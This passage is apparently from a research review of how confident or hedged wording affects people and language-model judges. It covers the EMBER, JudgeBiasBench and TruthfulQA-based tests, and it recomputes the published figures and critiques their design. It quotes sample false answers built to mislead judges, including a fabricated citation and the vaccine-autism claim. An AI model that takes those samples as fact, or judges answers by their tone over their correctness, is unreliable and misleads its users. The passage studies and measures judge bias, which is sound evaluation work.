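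When feedback was for sale, people also bought it less often if the adviser was confident (0.63 times out of five on average) than if the adviser was cautious (1.58 times). Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice the influence of cautious ones (0.83 against 0.42), but among buyers there was no difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because people chose whether to buy, and those who did may have been more sceptical to begin with.

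These experiments suggest that listeners punish misplaced confidence only when they can easily see the error. Even then, the punishment may be limited. In both of Sah and colleagues' studies, people who saw an adviser fail rated a confident adviser lower than a cautious one, but did not give the confident adviser's figures significantly less weight. This is a problem for arbitration, where a party may appear before an arbiter only once and often nobody can verify the central claim. A flat denial might also make the arbiter less likely to check the site log for evidence against it.

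### People reading answers from AI systems

The same habits affect how people use chatbots. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and showed them only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Since they never saw the answer itself, they had to decide mostly from its tone and their own knowledge.

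People relied less on answers that opened with a hedge. They also relied more on plain answers than on ones with strengtheners such as "definitely", which fits the courtroom finding that plain speech does best. A model can therefore sound very sure without ever using a strengthener. Bilingual speakers were more likely to disregard a hedge when they read it in Japanese than when they read its English translation. Hedges are common in ordinary Japanese, so readers may take them as a normal way of speaking.

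In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Certainty accounted for 12 per cent of the variation left after taking out the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.12). Whether the advice was correct had a smaller effect (0.03).

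A confident tone does not always make people more trusting. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI-written moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario, with the reasoning behind it. The researchers varied the wording of the reasoning and planted errors in some of it. The hedged version used "might" and "perhaps", the neutral one "likely", and the confident one "definitely" or "without doubt". The confident wording had no detectable effect on whether people agreed with the judgment or said they would trust the system (estimated changes of −0.08 and 0.00 on seven-point scales). Readers could see the picture and the scenario, so they may have relied on their own moral views.

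But the confident wording made people less likely to report an error in the reasoning. It multiplied the odds of reporting one by about 0.61 compared with the neutral wording, which would lower a 50 per cent rate to about 38 per cent. The estimate covers sound and flawed reasoning together, and people reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the sound explanations. The confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. Asking people how much they trusted the system would not have revealed this effect.

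Telling people about uncertainty does not reliably make them check more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying an AI system's uncertainty other than hedging in the text. Showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the system more. Showing uncertainty about relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have used the display instead of checking for themselves. In contrast, Sah and colleagues' participants bought more feedback when an adviser was unsure.

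Hedges can help readers catch errors if they appear where the speaker is wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks it out. They asked 210 people to judge whether the system had picked the right piece. People who saw only the system's usual messages accepted 78 per cent of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and hedged on the wrong moves, people accepted only 36 per cent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones. The improvement came partly from the descriptions, and the researchers used their knowledge of which moves were wrong to place the hedges.

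A real system would have to decide for itself when to hedge. When the researchers placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, people heeded them but did not make better decisions. That uncertainty predicted poorly which moves were wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Sadi and colleagues found a similar value, 0.56, for the hedges models use unprompted. Readers who take such hedges seriously will reject some right answers along with the wrong ones.

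## Do language-model judges mark down correct answers that are hedged?

Some language-model judges do mark down correct answers that are hedged, but the size of the penalty depends on the hedge and on whether the judge rates the answer alone or against another. The two most direct tests seem to disagree. In EMBER, GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the correct answers it had previously accepted when a hedge was added to them. In a later study, a smaller model from the same family accepted nearly every hedged answer on its own, but almost always chose the unhedged one when comparing two correct answers.

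### Single answers with a reference answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty* tested five models commonly used as judges in 2024. In the pointwise items, the judges had a reference answer and could reply only "Yes" or "No". The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's 844 correct answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | Strengthened | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
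| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

When a hedge was added, the share of correct answers that Llama 3 8B marked as correct fell by about 47 percentage points, or roughly 400 answers. The judge had the reference answer, so the hedge added no useful information. The same hedges had a smaller effect on Bing's correct answers, where the share fell by 26 points for Llama 3 8B and by 7 points, rather than 19, for GPT-4o. It isn't clear why the effect was smaller for Bing's answers.

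The figures for GPT-4 Turbo correct what looks like a slip in the published results. The study's main table has this judge accepting slightly more correct answers when they are hedged (88.5 per cent, against 86.5 for plain ones), and the text treats it as an exception to the general pattern. But the study also reports results separately for the two quiz collections that supplied the questions, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted fewer hedged answers in both. Weighting those results by the number of answers gives:

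plain: (394 × 84.5 + 450 × 98.0) / 844 = 91.7

hedged: (394 × 81.0 + 450 × 95.1) / 844 = 88.5

The main table lists exactly these figures for wrong answers, so somebody almost certainly swapped the two columns. All five judges therefore marked down correct answers that were hedged.

The verdict switch rate, which counts changes in both directions, helps to show whether a fall like this is a consistent bias or partly instability. When hedges were added to the correct answers, almost all of GPT-4o's switches went against the hedged answer, with 19.4 per cent of its verdicts changing from right to wrong and 0.4 per cent from wrong to right. Its switch rate was therefore 19.8 per cent, and its accuracy fell by 19.0 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less consistent, with 7.0 per cent of its verdicts changing from right to wrong and 1.8 per cent from wrong to right.

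The same tendency makes a judge look better on wrong answers. Llama 3 8B accepted 53 per cent of GPT-4's wrong answers in their plain form but only 13 per cent when they were hedged. It had become more likely to say "No" to any hedged answer, right or wrong, rather than better at spotting errors. Across all 1,000 of GPT-4's answers, hedging lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from about 91 per cent to about 76 per cent, because far more of the answers were correct than wrong.

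All five judges accepted plain answers most often, then strengthened ones, then hedged ones. The order mostly held for Bing's answers too. Strengtheners such as "I am certain" may have hurt correct answers because they add words to a sentence that was complete without them, sometimes clumsily, as with "Confidence level: high". If certainty itself neither helps nor hurts, the drop for strengthened answers roughly measures the effect of adding any marker. On that assumption, about 1.5 points of GPT-4o's 19-point drop for hedged answers came from having a marker at all, and the other 17.5 came from the doubt. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, having a marker accounted for 4.7 of the 5.2 points lost, so its results are weak evidence of a bias against doubt in particular.

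### Pairs of answers without a reference answer

EMBER's pairwise items do not include a reference answer. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct one of the two answers, averaged over both orders.

| Judge | Both plain | Correct one hedged | Wrong one hedged | Both hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 94.1 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 87.2 |
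| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 96.2 | 93.1 |

Hedging counted against whichever answer contained it. When only the correct answer was hedged, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance. When both answers were hedged, 22.1 per cent of its verdicts changed, but accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because 10.1 per cent went from right to wrong and 12.0 per cent went from wrong to right.

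The judges again preferred plain answers to strengthened ones. GPT-4o picked the correct answer 95.1 per cent of the time when only the wrong one had a strengthener and 90.9 per cent when only the correct one did. Every judge also picked a hedged correct answer slightly more often when the wrong answer was strengthened than when it was plain. Llama 3 8B picked it 52.2 per cent of the time against a strengthened wrong answer and 46.8 per cent against a plain one.

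The judges that were better at finding the correct answer were also less affected by hedges, as we would expect if judges rely on tone mainly when they cannot check a claim. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation less well. It lost only 5 points in the pairs, where it had to rely on its own knowledge, but 19 points on GPT-4's single answers, where it had the reference answer. If it were using hedges as evidence, it should have lost more in the pairs.

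The EMBER team also tested how hedging might affect a developer's comparison of two models. They asked Llama 3 70B to choose between outputs from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. In these pairs, both outputs could be right, or neither. GPT-4o won 58.6 per cent of the comparisons when neither model's outputs had markers, but only 22.8 per cent after the team added hedges to its outputs.

A developer who trained a model to admit doubt could therefore see its rating fall even if its answers were just as good. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a well-calibrated model would hedge only when it was unsure. The 36-point fall is more than twice the same judge's 16.5-point fall on the ordinary EMBER pairs, where one answer was always wrong, so hedges may matter more when the judge cannot choose by correctness.

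### Human graders on the same items

People given a reference answer hardly reacted to the markers. The EMBER team took 100 of the pointwise items and gave each version to a different group of three people. The graders gave the correct verdict 87.3 per cent of the time for both plain and strengthened answers and 87.0 per cent of the time for hedged ones, a difference of one verdict out of 300.

This does not conflict with the human studies of witnesses and advisers, because people in those studies often had no way to check what they heard. These graders were given the correct answer and instructed to decide whether the candidate answer matched it.

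The sample is too small to rule out a modest human bias. If the 300 verdicts in each group were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points either way. The true margin is wider because the same three people gave all the verdicts in a group. A penalty as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown up, but one the size of GPT-4 Turbo's might not have. The graders also agreed with one another less about hedged answers, with an average kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for plain ones.

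### Hedges that sound like refusals

Many of EMBER's hedges express much more doubt than "I think". EMBER uses each hedge in proportion to how often it occurs in models' own output. "I'm not sure" makes up about 12 per cent of the hedges, "I cannot say for certain" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" about 10 per cent each, "seems unlikely" 7 per cent, and "I don't know" 4 per cent.

Some hedges are hard to add without changing the claim. "I don't know, but it was Neil Young" partly retracts the answer, and "It seems unlikely that it was Neil Young" means nearly the opposite of the original. GPT-4o inserted the hedges under instructions to keep the meaning, and the human checkers edited only about 2 per cent of the pointwise answers.

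A judge that treats hedges as refusals gets the same score as one that penalizes doubt. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" and "seems unlikely" make up 21 per cent of the hedges. A judge that rejected every answer containing one of these phrases and ignored all other hedges would have marked down about as many answers as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's average could therefore come from a few phrases, though this doesn't prove that it does. Llama 3 8B marked down too many answers for these three phrases to be the whole explanation.

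Misreading hedged answers as refusals would also help explain why GPT-4o lost more on single answers than in pairs. A judge that takes a single answer for a refusal can answer "No", but in a pair it has to choose one of the two, and a refusal that names the right person may still look better than a wrong answer. The misreading would still be an error, because the human graders accepted the hedged answers almost as often as the plain ones and so evidently took few of them for refusals.

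### A penalty that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested whether judges also penalize hedges in languages other than English. They compared English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English. Their hedges were mild, such as "I think" and "probably". The answers they call "assertive" are what this report calls plain assertions, with no strengtheners. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o.

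Datta and Baitalik began with a pilot of 80 items based on five questions. The judge accepted 19 of the 20 correct plain answers (95 per cent) but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones (60 per cent). This seemed to confirm EMBER's result, but the samples were small. When they read through the errors, they also found that some of the templates were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi, and that the judge could have misread them.

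They then rewrote the templates as simple, natural sentences and added automatic checks for problems such as wrong labels, duplicates and unexpected scripts. The final set has 320 factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, in four language varieties and two styles:

320 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 5,120 items

The judge saw a reference answer and decided whether each candidate answer was correct. It was right on 99.8 per cent of items for both plain and hedged answers. It accepted 1,278 of 1,280 correct plain answers and 1,279 of 1,280 correct hedged ones. Seven of its ten errors involved a question where the test marked "Luna" as a wrong answer for the Moon, so those errors were unrelated to hedging.

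The pilot is a warning for similar tests, since a 35-point penalty can come partly from badly written sentences. It is unclear how much of the penalty did, because Datta and Baitalik also increased the number of questions from five to 320 when they repaired the templates. Running the old and new templates on the same questions would separate the effects of the two changes.

They also showed the judge pairs of answers in random order, and it could choose the more correct answer or declare a tie.

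| Pair | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, plain wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge that accepted practically every hedged answer when grading them one at a time never chose one over an equally correct plain answer. But it chose a hedged correct answer over a plain wrong one almost every time. Datta and Baitalik conclude that the judge preferred plain wording only when correctness did not decide the choice.

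### Why a comparison can reveal a hidden preference

A single rating can hide a small preference because it has few possible values. Suppose a judge gives an answer 10 points for being correct, none for being wrong, and an extra 0.1 for not hedging. It accepts any single answer with more than 5 points. A correct answer gets 10.1 points if it is unhedged and 10 if it is hedged, so the judge accepts both and the ratings are the same.

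When the judge has to choose between those two answers, it always picks the one that scores 10.1 over the one that scores 10. A hedged correct answer still beats a plain wrong one, by 10 to 0.1. The judge could pick the plain answer in 1,276 of 1,280 comparisons even if its preference for plain wording were weak, as long as that preference was larger than the random variation in its scores.

This simple model predicts that the plain answer should also win, by 0.1 to 0, when both answers are wrong, but the judge declared a tie in 89 per cent of those pairs. The ties also show that the judge could declare one, so nothing forced it to choose between two correct answers. Perhaps it first checks each answer against the reference and considers the wording only if both pass.

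The judge may also have preferred the plain answers because they were closer to the reference answer, since Datta and Baitalik point out that a short plain answer looks more like the reference than a hedged one. If the reference is "Neil Young", then "It was Neil Young" is a closer match than "I think it was probably Neil Young". A good control would be an opening of similar length that expresses no doubt, such as "To answer the question". If the judge rejected that version as often as the hedged one, the preference would be for brevity or a close match rather than confidence.

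Other studies have also found that style affects model judges more when they compare answers than when they rate each one alone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers each of four open-weight judges preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive tone and ran the judges again. The preference flipped in 35.5 per cent of cases when the judges compared the answers directly, but in only 9.0 per cent when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

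Assertiveness may not have caused all of those flips. Tripathi and colleagues also made wordier and more flattering versions, which flipped 35.2 and 34.9 per cent of the direct comparisons. It would be a coincidence if three such different changes had almost the same effect, so some of the flips may have come from having a newer model rewrite the answer. That would also help reconcile this result with EMBER, in which adding phrases such as "I am certain" made answers less popular. The gap between 35.5 and 9.0 per cent is still informative, because both methods used the same rewritten answers.

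The same team tested the judges on pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, with one answer rewritten for style. The team told the judges to assess only the formatting and allowed ties, but the judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons. When they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. Datta and Baitalik's judge was therefore not unusual in picking a winner between two equally good answers.

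Style can also outweigh a real difference in quality, at least when that difference is harder to see than whether a short answer matches the reference. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) used 319 pairs in which one answer followed the user's instruction and the other only looked better. GPT-4o-mini identified the right answer in 78 per cent of pairs when it scored the answers separately and in 68 per cent when it compared them directly. The pairs did not test hedges in particular.

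Jeong and colleagues compare this to a job interview, where an interviewer may favour the more fluent of two engineers over the one with better technical skills. They also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong choices, and 64 accurately described the weaknesses of the answer the judge then chose. The judges often identified the relevant fault but did not give it enough weight.

Comparing answers directly also has advantages. On 1,131 judgments in which neither answer was written to mislead, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people 67 per cent of the time when it compared the answers and 62 per cent when it scored them separately. Seeing both answers can help a judge notice real differences as well as superficial ones.

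An arbiter usually has to compare the parties' accounts. If the contractor's and the client's accounts of the telephone call seem equally plausible, even a slight preference for unhedged wording could decide the case. Unlike Datta and Baitalik's judge, the arbiter would have some reason to consider the hedge, because there is no reference answer and only one party can be right. But the arbiter would find for the client whether it thought the client 51 or 99 per cent likely to be right, so the verdict would not show how weak that reason was.

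### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies conflict only on answers judged singly, since both found that judges prefer unhedged wording when comparing pairs. The size of the judge is unlikely to explain the conflict. In EMBER, hedging swayed Llama 3 8B far more than Llama 3 70B, so a small judge such as GPT-4o-mini might be expected to penalize hedging more, not less. Datta and Baitalik tested no other model, however, so GPT-4o-mini may be unusually good at ignoring hedges.

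Another possible explanation is that EMBER has more borderline answers, but its results count against this being the main reason. GPT-4o-mini had an easy task in the later study, because the short answers either matched the reference or did not. EMBER uses real chatbot answers, and a hedge might lead a judge to reject a borderline answer such as "the early 20th century" for "1930s". If that were the main reason, the penalty should be smaller on the easier of EMBER's two quiz collections. When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's correct answers, the penalty was larger there, with hedging lowering acceptance from 98.4 per cent to 76.7, compared with a fall from 86.0 to 70.1 on the harder collection. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern.

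The wording of the hedges is a more likely explanation. "I think" and "probably" make it clear that the speaker is giving an answer, but with "I cannot provide a definitive answer" this isn't clear until the next clause. Datta and Baitalik's own pilot also suggests this explanation, because at least part of its large penalty came from sentences that the judge could misread.

The prompts also differed. Datta and Baitalik asked the judge whether the answer was semantically correct, which is a more direct instruction to ignore style. Changing the prompt can alter how much markers affect a judge.

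Swapping the hedges between the two studies would test this explanation. If "I think" caused little loss when added to EMBER's answers and "I don't know, but" caused a large loss in the later study's templates, the wording of the hedge would be the main cause. Reporting EMBER's results separately for each hedge would take less work, since it would need no new verdicts. For now, a judge with a reference answer will probably accept a correct answer that begins with "I think", but this is less certain when the answer begins with something close to a refusal.

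### Newer judges

Nobody seems to have rerun EMBER on the leading models of 2026. The closest test had the opposite result. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" in 96 answers to questions about images, then had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 score both versions. All three gave the hedged versions higher average scores, by 0.20, 0.17 and 0.17 points respectively. Claude Opus 5's average rose from 2.19 to 2.35.

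The hedges may not have caused the rise, because the new versions were also longer. Each one began with a phrase such as "Based on the visual information in the image" and ended with a sentence of filler about the picture. The answer "No one is sitting on the bench. It is empty" more than tripled in length. The extra words may have raised the judges' scores enough to outweigh a small penalty for the hedges.

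Most of the answers also contained mistakes, with the judges flagging between 56 and 64 per cent of the originals for describing things that were not in the image. A hedge can reasonably help a wrong answer. If there is no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is a less serious error than "there is a dog". The results do not separate right answers from wrong ones, so they do not show how these judges treat correct answers that are hedged. They do make it less likely that current judges penalise a mild phrase such as "appears to be" as severely as Llama 3 8B penalised EMBER's hedges.

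Liang and colleagues also examined a large set of ratings by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The team did not control the content of the answers, so the preferred ones may have been better for other reasons. When the team trained a small model on preferences of this kind, it used 2.3 times as many hedges as before. This is the opposite of the effect EMBER warned about, which was that model judges would discourage hedging.

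Some newer evidence still suggests that model judges favour confident wording in comparisons. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) report in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that signs of confidence shifted model judges' choices between summaries even when the summaries were otherwise identical. That fits the tie-breaker explanation, because judges comparing otherwise identical summaries have nothing else to choose by.

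## Can a confident wrong answer beat a hedged right one?

A confident wrong answer can beat a hedged right one, but this seldom happens with strong recent judge models on familiar subjects. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the hedged right answer over the confident wrong one in 99 per cent of pairs. In another, Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, reversed about two thirds of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was made to sound more confident than the better one.

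Here a difference in tone has to outweigh a difference in correctness, which it doesn't when both answers are correct. Datta and Baitalik's judge nearly always picked a hedged right answer over an unhedged wrong one, though EMBER's weakest judge did so only about half the time. Other researchers have since widened the gap in tone by rewriting the wrong answer to sound more certain and the right one to sound less certain.

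### Reversing the tone of a pair

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a collection of tests for twelve biases in model judges. The assertiveness test uses 500 pairs of answers to users' requests, each with a human verdict on which answer was better. It includes only pairs in which the worse answer is no more than twice as long as the better one, to keep length from distorting the results.

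Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers, weakening or removing assertive wording in the better one and adding some to the worse one, while changing as little else as possible. In the team's illustration, the better answer is "0.9 is greater than 0.11" and the worse one is "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9". The better answer is a plain assertion, so the test measures the effect of a difference in tone, not hedging specifically. "Better" also doesn't always mean "true", because people may prefer an answer for being more helpful or complete.

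A rewrite can accidentally change which answer is better. To catch such cases, the team had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the rewritten answers, and kept only the 351 of 500 pairs where the model's choice matched the original human verdict.

The filter could also hide some of the bias it is meant to isolate. It dropped any pair where a confident tone misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those pairs might mislead other judges too. This probably accounts for only part of the 149 lost pairs, because strong judges often disagree with the human verdicts anyway. On three JudgeBiasBench test sets without this filter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human verdict on only 74 to 80 per cent of the original pairs.

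Two doctoral students checked 16 of the surviving assertiveness pairs. They found that the rewrite had added the intended tone in 15 pairs and preserved which answer was better in 15. These results are reassuring, but 16 pairs are too few to estimate the method's error rate precisely.

### The bias sensitivity rate

Zhou and colleagues summarise each judge's results with a bias sensitivity rate:

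bias sensitivity rate = pairs judged rightly before the rewrite and wrongly after it / pairs judged rightly before the rewrite

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs and gets 80 right in their original wording. After the rewrite, it gets 12 of those 80 wrong, so the rate is 12 / 80, or 15 per cent. The rate excludes the 20 pairs it got wrong at the start because the change in tone didn't cause those errors.

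Because those 20 pairs are left out, however, the rate misses any that the judge now gets right. If it gets 5 of them right, its accuracy has fallen only from 80 to 73 per cent, but the rate of changes from right to wrong is still 15 per cent. A rate that counts changes in only one direction will also include some that have nothing to do with tone.

A judge that tone does not affect at all can still have a bias sensitivity rate above zero. For example, such a judge might reliably pick the right answer in 80 of 100 pairs and pick at random in the other 20. On the original wording, it gets 10 of those 20 right, for a total of 90. When it picks at random again on the rewritten pairs, about 5 of the 10 correct picks become wrong, so its bias sensitivity rate is 5 / 90, or 5.6 per cent. About 5 of the 10 wrong picks also become right, so its accuracy stays at 90 per cent.

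If a judge is right on a share *a* of the original pairs, and the rewrite makes it neither more nor less likely to be right on any of them, this kind of chance produces an expected rate of at most 1 − *a*. The expected rate reaches that maximum only if the judge is equally likely to be right on every pair. For a judge with 90 per cent accuracy, the maximum is 10 per cent. The judge in the example stayed below it because most of its answers had little or no chance of changing.

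The better solution is to measure the noise directly. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent each judge the original prompt twice. They define the "excess" as the share of verdicts that changed when they altered the prompt, minus the share that changed when they repeated it. The correction matters even for current models. On a set of ordinary user requests, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3 per cent of its verdicts when given the same prompt again, while GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.8 per cent.

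### Which judges a confident tone misled

The table gives results for 12 of the 18 judges in JudgeBiasBench. The reward models in it are trained on human preferences to score answers, and developers use such models to train other models.

| Judge | Kind | Right on the original pairs (%) | Of those, wrong after the rewrite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 87.2 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2 | General | 85.2 | 9.0 |
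| o4-mini | General | 88.6 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | General | 75.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General | 70.1 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General | 67.5 | 35.3 |
| JudgeLM 7B | Trained to judge | 53.0 | 26.3 |
| Selene Mini 8B | Trained to judge | 80.1 | 43.8 |
| Auto-J 13B | Trained to judge | 67.0 | 45.5 |
| Prometheus 7B | Trained to judge | 64.1 | 68.4 |
| Skywork Reward V2 (Llama 8B) | Reward model | 86.0 | 6.3 |
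| Skywork Reward v0.2 (Llama 8B) | Reward model | 81.8 | 21.6 |

Chance cannot explain the result for Prometheus. It was right on 64.1 per cent of the original pairs, so chance alone should produce a rate of at most about 36 per cent, but the actual rate was 68.4 per cent. Selene Mini and Auto-J also far exceeded the maximum rates expected from chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of 35.3 per cent is only slightly above its maximum of 32.5 per cent, but a judge would have to be equally unsure about every pair to reach that maximum by chance, so tone probably had a considerable effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo too.

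The low rates are harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed about 18 of 306 correct verdicts and o4-mini about 32 of 311, and chance alone could produce both rates. Some of these reversals may be real effects of tone, but the assertiveness results don't show how many. The two models also differ by only about 14 verdicts, so it would be unwise to rank them on that difference.

Zhou and colleagues do report changes in both directions for all twelve biases combined. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, which is what a real bias would look like. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes were much closer to even, at 384 and 291. Its bias sensitivity rate across all the biases was 10.2 per cent, but its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. (The filter may have helped it a little, because for most of the biases the rewritten pairs had to be ones that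 a strong judge got right.)

The models trained to judge did surprisingly badly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such training may teach models to rely on superficial signs of quality. The table is not a fair test of the training, because the general models in it include much larger and newer ones. A closer comparison is between Selene Mini and the model it builds on, Llama 3.1 8B. Across all twelve biases combined, Selene Mini had a rate of 23.9 per cent, lower than the ordinary Llama's 31.6 per cent, which is evidence against the suggested explanation. Selene Mini's high rate for assertiveness could still be a result of its training, since the combined figure may not reflect a weakness on one bias.

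Model size does not decide how easily a confident tone misleads a judge, either. Skywork Reward V2 has only 8 billion parameters, but it was misled about as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scoring each answer separately, as reward models do, should help but is not enough. Tripathi and colleagues found that style affected separate scores less than direct comparisons, yet the older Skywork model also scores answers separately and reversed 21.6 per cent of its correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues attribute the newer version's improvement to its larger and better-checked set of human preferences.

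A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs does not reliably predict how well it resists the influence of tone. Selene Mini's accuracy on the original pairs was 10 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 7B's, but its bias sensitivity rate was almost twice as high. A developer choosing between the two by accuracy alone would have picked the one that confident wording misled more often.

### Confident falsehoods against hedged truths

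JudgeBiasBench leaves some room for argument about which answer is better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead took 500 questions with factual answers from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and paired a true answer to each with a false one. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the false answer to sound certain and the true one to sound unsure. The judges saw the two in random order, with instructions to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias.

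Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer over the confident falsehood in 99.0 per cent of 500 pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8 per cent and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4 per cent.

Yin and colleagues did not test the judges on the same pairs in neutral wording, so tone may not have caused all of these errors. A judge that has learned a misconception will choose it in any tone. The error rate is therefore an upper limit on how often tone turned a right verdict into a wrong one. For Claude Opus 4.6, that is at most one pair in a hundred.

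For the other two judges, tone probably caused some of the errors. When the prompt warned them that confident wording can hide falsehoods, their errors fell by about half, to 18 for Gemma and 20 for gpt-oss. This is not conclusive, because the less certain answer was always the right one in this set. A warning that only made the judges suspicious of certainty would also have raised their scores.

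The main results have the same weakness. A judge could have scored 100 per cent without any information about hair, phones or vaccines by always choosing the answer that sounded less sure. Some judges may have a slight bias in that direction, since those in EMBER preferred plain answers to strengthened ones. Phrases such as "It is an indisputable fact that" may make a strong model more likely to reject an answer, especially on questions that are obviously about myths. Lukassen and colleagues warn more generally that if researchers put a feature only on the worse answer, a judge biased against that feature will look robust, or even accurate. To rule this out, Yin and colleagues would need a matching set of pairs in which the true answer is confident and the false one is hedged, as would JudgeBiasBench.

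Some of the "hedged" answers also had no hedge. In the team's own example, about what happens to hair and fingernails after death, the false answer begins "It is an indisputable fact that", while the true one plainly states that "nothing in particular" happens to them. If models dislike hedges more than plain statements, this pair is easier for the judge than one whose true answer is hedged. The researchers checked 50 of the pairs by hand and were satisfied that the rewrites read naturally and kept the facts, but they do not report how many true answers expressed doubt.

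### Why invented citations did more harm

The same three judges did much worse when the false answer came with an invented source. Yin and colleagues built another set of 500 pairs from TruthfulQA, in which Llama 3.3 70B added fake studies and academic language to the false answers and made the true ones more casual. One false answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as documenting that phones die if charged past 100 per cent.

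| Judge | Chose the truth over a confident falsehood (%) | Chose the truth over a falsehood with invented citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 78.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 51.0 |

The results for confident falsehoods can roughly stand in for the missing baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 made only 5 errors on those, so if the questions were about equally hard, ignorance is unlikely to explain most of its 106 errors on falsehoods with citations.

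Unlike a strengthener, a citation names a source that might exist. A judge without a search tool cannot look up the source, and may treat a published study as more reliable on phone batteries than its own answer. That makes the judge's mistake easier to understand, although its task was to pick the correct answer and it could apparently answer most of the questions correctly itself.

Hedges may have made this worse. In one pair, the true answer says that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism but ends "not totally sure though". The false one says that Andrew Wakefield documented such a link in a 1998 *Lancet* paper. The question asks what link that paper confirmed, so the false answer also seems to fit the question better. A judge that chose the false answer could have been responding to the citation, the hedge or the loaded question.

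Citations do not always help an answer. Lukassen and colleagues added invented books, links and quotations to one of two answers to ordinary user questions. Most of their judges were "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Adding a citation to an answer tended to make these models less likely to choose it. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 per cent when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41 per cent when it was on the better one. Some of the citations were implausible, which may explain this. The citations in Yin and colleagues' set were part of the answer itself, and the rewrite had also made the competing answer less polished.

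### When the wrong side can argue

A party to a dispute can give reasons as well as sound certain. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested this with a short debate about TruthfulQA questions. One debater received the true answer and had to explain it neutrally. The other received a false answer and had to defend it forcefully and emotionally, without admitting doubt. A judge read both statements in random order, chose the one it considered correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The same model played all three roles, and the team repeated the test with five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

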